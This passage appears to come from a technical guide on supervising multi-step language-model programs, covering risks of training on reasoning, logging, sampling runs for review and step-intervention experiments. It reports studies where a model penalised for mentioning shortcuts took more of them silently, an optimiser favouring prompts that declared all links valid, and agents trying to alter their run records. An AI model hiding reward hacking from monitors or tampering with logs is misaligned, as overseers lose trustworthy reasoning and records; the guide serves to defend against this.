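Using what supervisors find in the reasoning as a training signal is risky. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that shows why. The run penalised a model for what it wrote about shortcuts in its reasoning, where a shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly. In the passage that Cheng quotes, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run.

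If the 26% means 100 shortcuts became 126, the reasoning would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end. A supervisor who counted only the mentions would think shortcuts had fallen by about 10%, although they had risen by 26%.

A cascade can create the same pressure without training any weights. If a program discards every thought that mentions a shortcut and tries again, it keeps the runs that avoided the shortcut and those that took it without saying so. Prompt tuning can also create this pressure, as when Biddulph and Carroll's optimiser favoured prompts that told the model to declare all its links valid. When a person finds a disclosed shortcut, it is better to fix whatever made the shortcut possible, such as a test that accepts an empty file, than to discourage the disclosure.

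This doesn't rule out feedback on steps, which process supervision depends on. Checking whether a passage really describes the placebo evaluates work that the next call will use, whereas penalising the word "shortcut" evaluates what the model admits. The distinction can become unclear, though, if a developer keeps revising a program until its explanations look convincing.

Training might also make reasoning more useful to a supervisor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that carries information about the model's own output. The method uses no monitor, so the model has no particular reader to learn to satisfy. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. These models were test cases, and it remains to be seen how well the method works on frontier models.

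### What to log

The log has to let someone reconstruct what information each call received. Ought's tool for this, the Interactive Composition Explorer, records the inputs and outputs of a program's functions, even when a run makes thousands of calls. It displays the calls as a tree that the developer can open one branch at a time. It also colours each piece of text that the program inserted into a prompt, so the developer can distinguish it from the template.

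A useful log for a cascade contains:

- the complete prompt of every call, after the program has filled it in, and the source of each inserted piece
- the raw output, before any parsing or trimming, with the model version and sampling settings
- any reasoning the provider returns, with a note if it is only a summary
- every tool request, its arguments and its result
- the attempts that the program discarded, including failed checks and losing votes
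- the version of the program, or the code itself if a model wrote it

Discarded attempts are easy to forget, but the log of the successful attempt alone would not show that 30 others had failed the check before it.

The program should write the log where the agents can't change it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to alter their own run records. Their reasoning still showed what they were doing, and METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in tampering with its reasoning.

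### What people should read

Reviewers should choose some of the runs they read at random. If 1% of runs contain a certain kind of fault, a random sample of 100 runs has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty run, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Reading whole runs is better than reading isolated steps, because many faults show up only when the reader compares a step with what came before it.

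Reading a random sample of steps gives an estimate of how common a problem is, but it will miss most individual cases. Reviewers should spend the rest of their time on steps where a mistake would do the most damage or where something looks unusual. These include the last step before an irreversible action, messages that summarise long documents, answers that passed only after many attempts, and steps where two models disagreed.

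Readers should see some of the steps before they see the final answer. A plausible answer makes weak reasoning easy to accept, and in a real case there is often no answer key to check it against. Mixing in a few steps with known faults also helps. If readers catch only half of these, the real error rate is probably about twice what they report, provided the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones.

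### Changing a step and rerunning the rest

Reading can't establish whether a step had any effect on the answer. An experiment can. Keep everything up to that step, change its text, run all the later calls again, and see how often the answer changes:

```python
def effect_of_step(run, step, new_text, answer, n):
    original = 0
    changed = 0
    for i in range(n):
        original += replay(run, step, run.output[step]) == answer
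        changed += replay(run, step, new_text) == answer
    return (original - changed) / n
```

`replay` replaces the step's output with the given text and reruns the later calls. The unchanged version needs rerunning too, because the answer may vary by chance. Any tools should work on a copy of the data, since a changed step may lead to requests that weren't made in the first run.

In the apple example, the program answers 12 with probability 0.9 after the thought "Multiply 3 by 4" and with probability 0.2 after "Multiply 3 by 4, then add 3". The effect of the change is 0.7. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error after $n$ reruns of each version is

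$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 20 reruns of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.11, so an effect of 0.7 would be unmistakable. Smaller effects need far more reruns, and detecting a change from 50% to 60% with 80% reliability takes almost 400 of each version. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released OpenAI's code for tests on written reasoning, some of which use interventions of this general kind. The release also includes a filter that makes the estimates more robust where noise dominates.

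It is worth making a second change as well, which rewords the step but keeps its meaning:

| Same meaning, new words | New meaning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays | Answer changes | Later calls use the step much as a reader would expect |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | Later calls ignore the step, have the information from elsewhere, or correct the change |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The wording carries something that the reader missed, or the program is sensitive to phrasing |

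The placebo program might select a passage that describes a saline injection, and still answer "saline" after a tester changes the injection to a sugar pill. The model may have learned about the trial in training, or another passage may mention saline. Removing the other passages and changing the trial's name would help distinguish these explanations.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the replaced step is useless. Two steps may contain the same information, in which case changing only one has no effect and the tester has to change both. A later call may also correct an absurd replacement, which is good behaviour but makes the step look unimportant. Replacements should therefore be wrong but believable, such as a different but common placebo.
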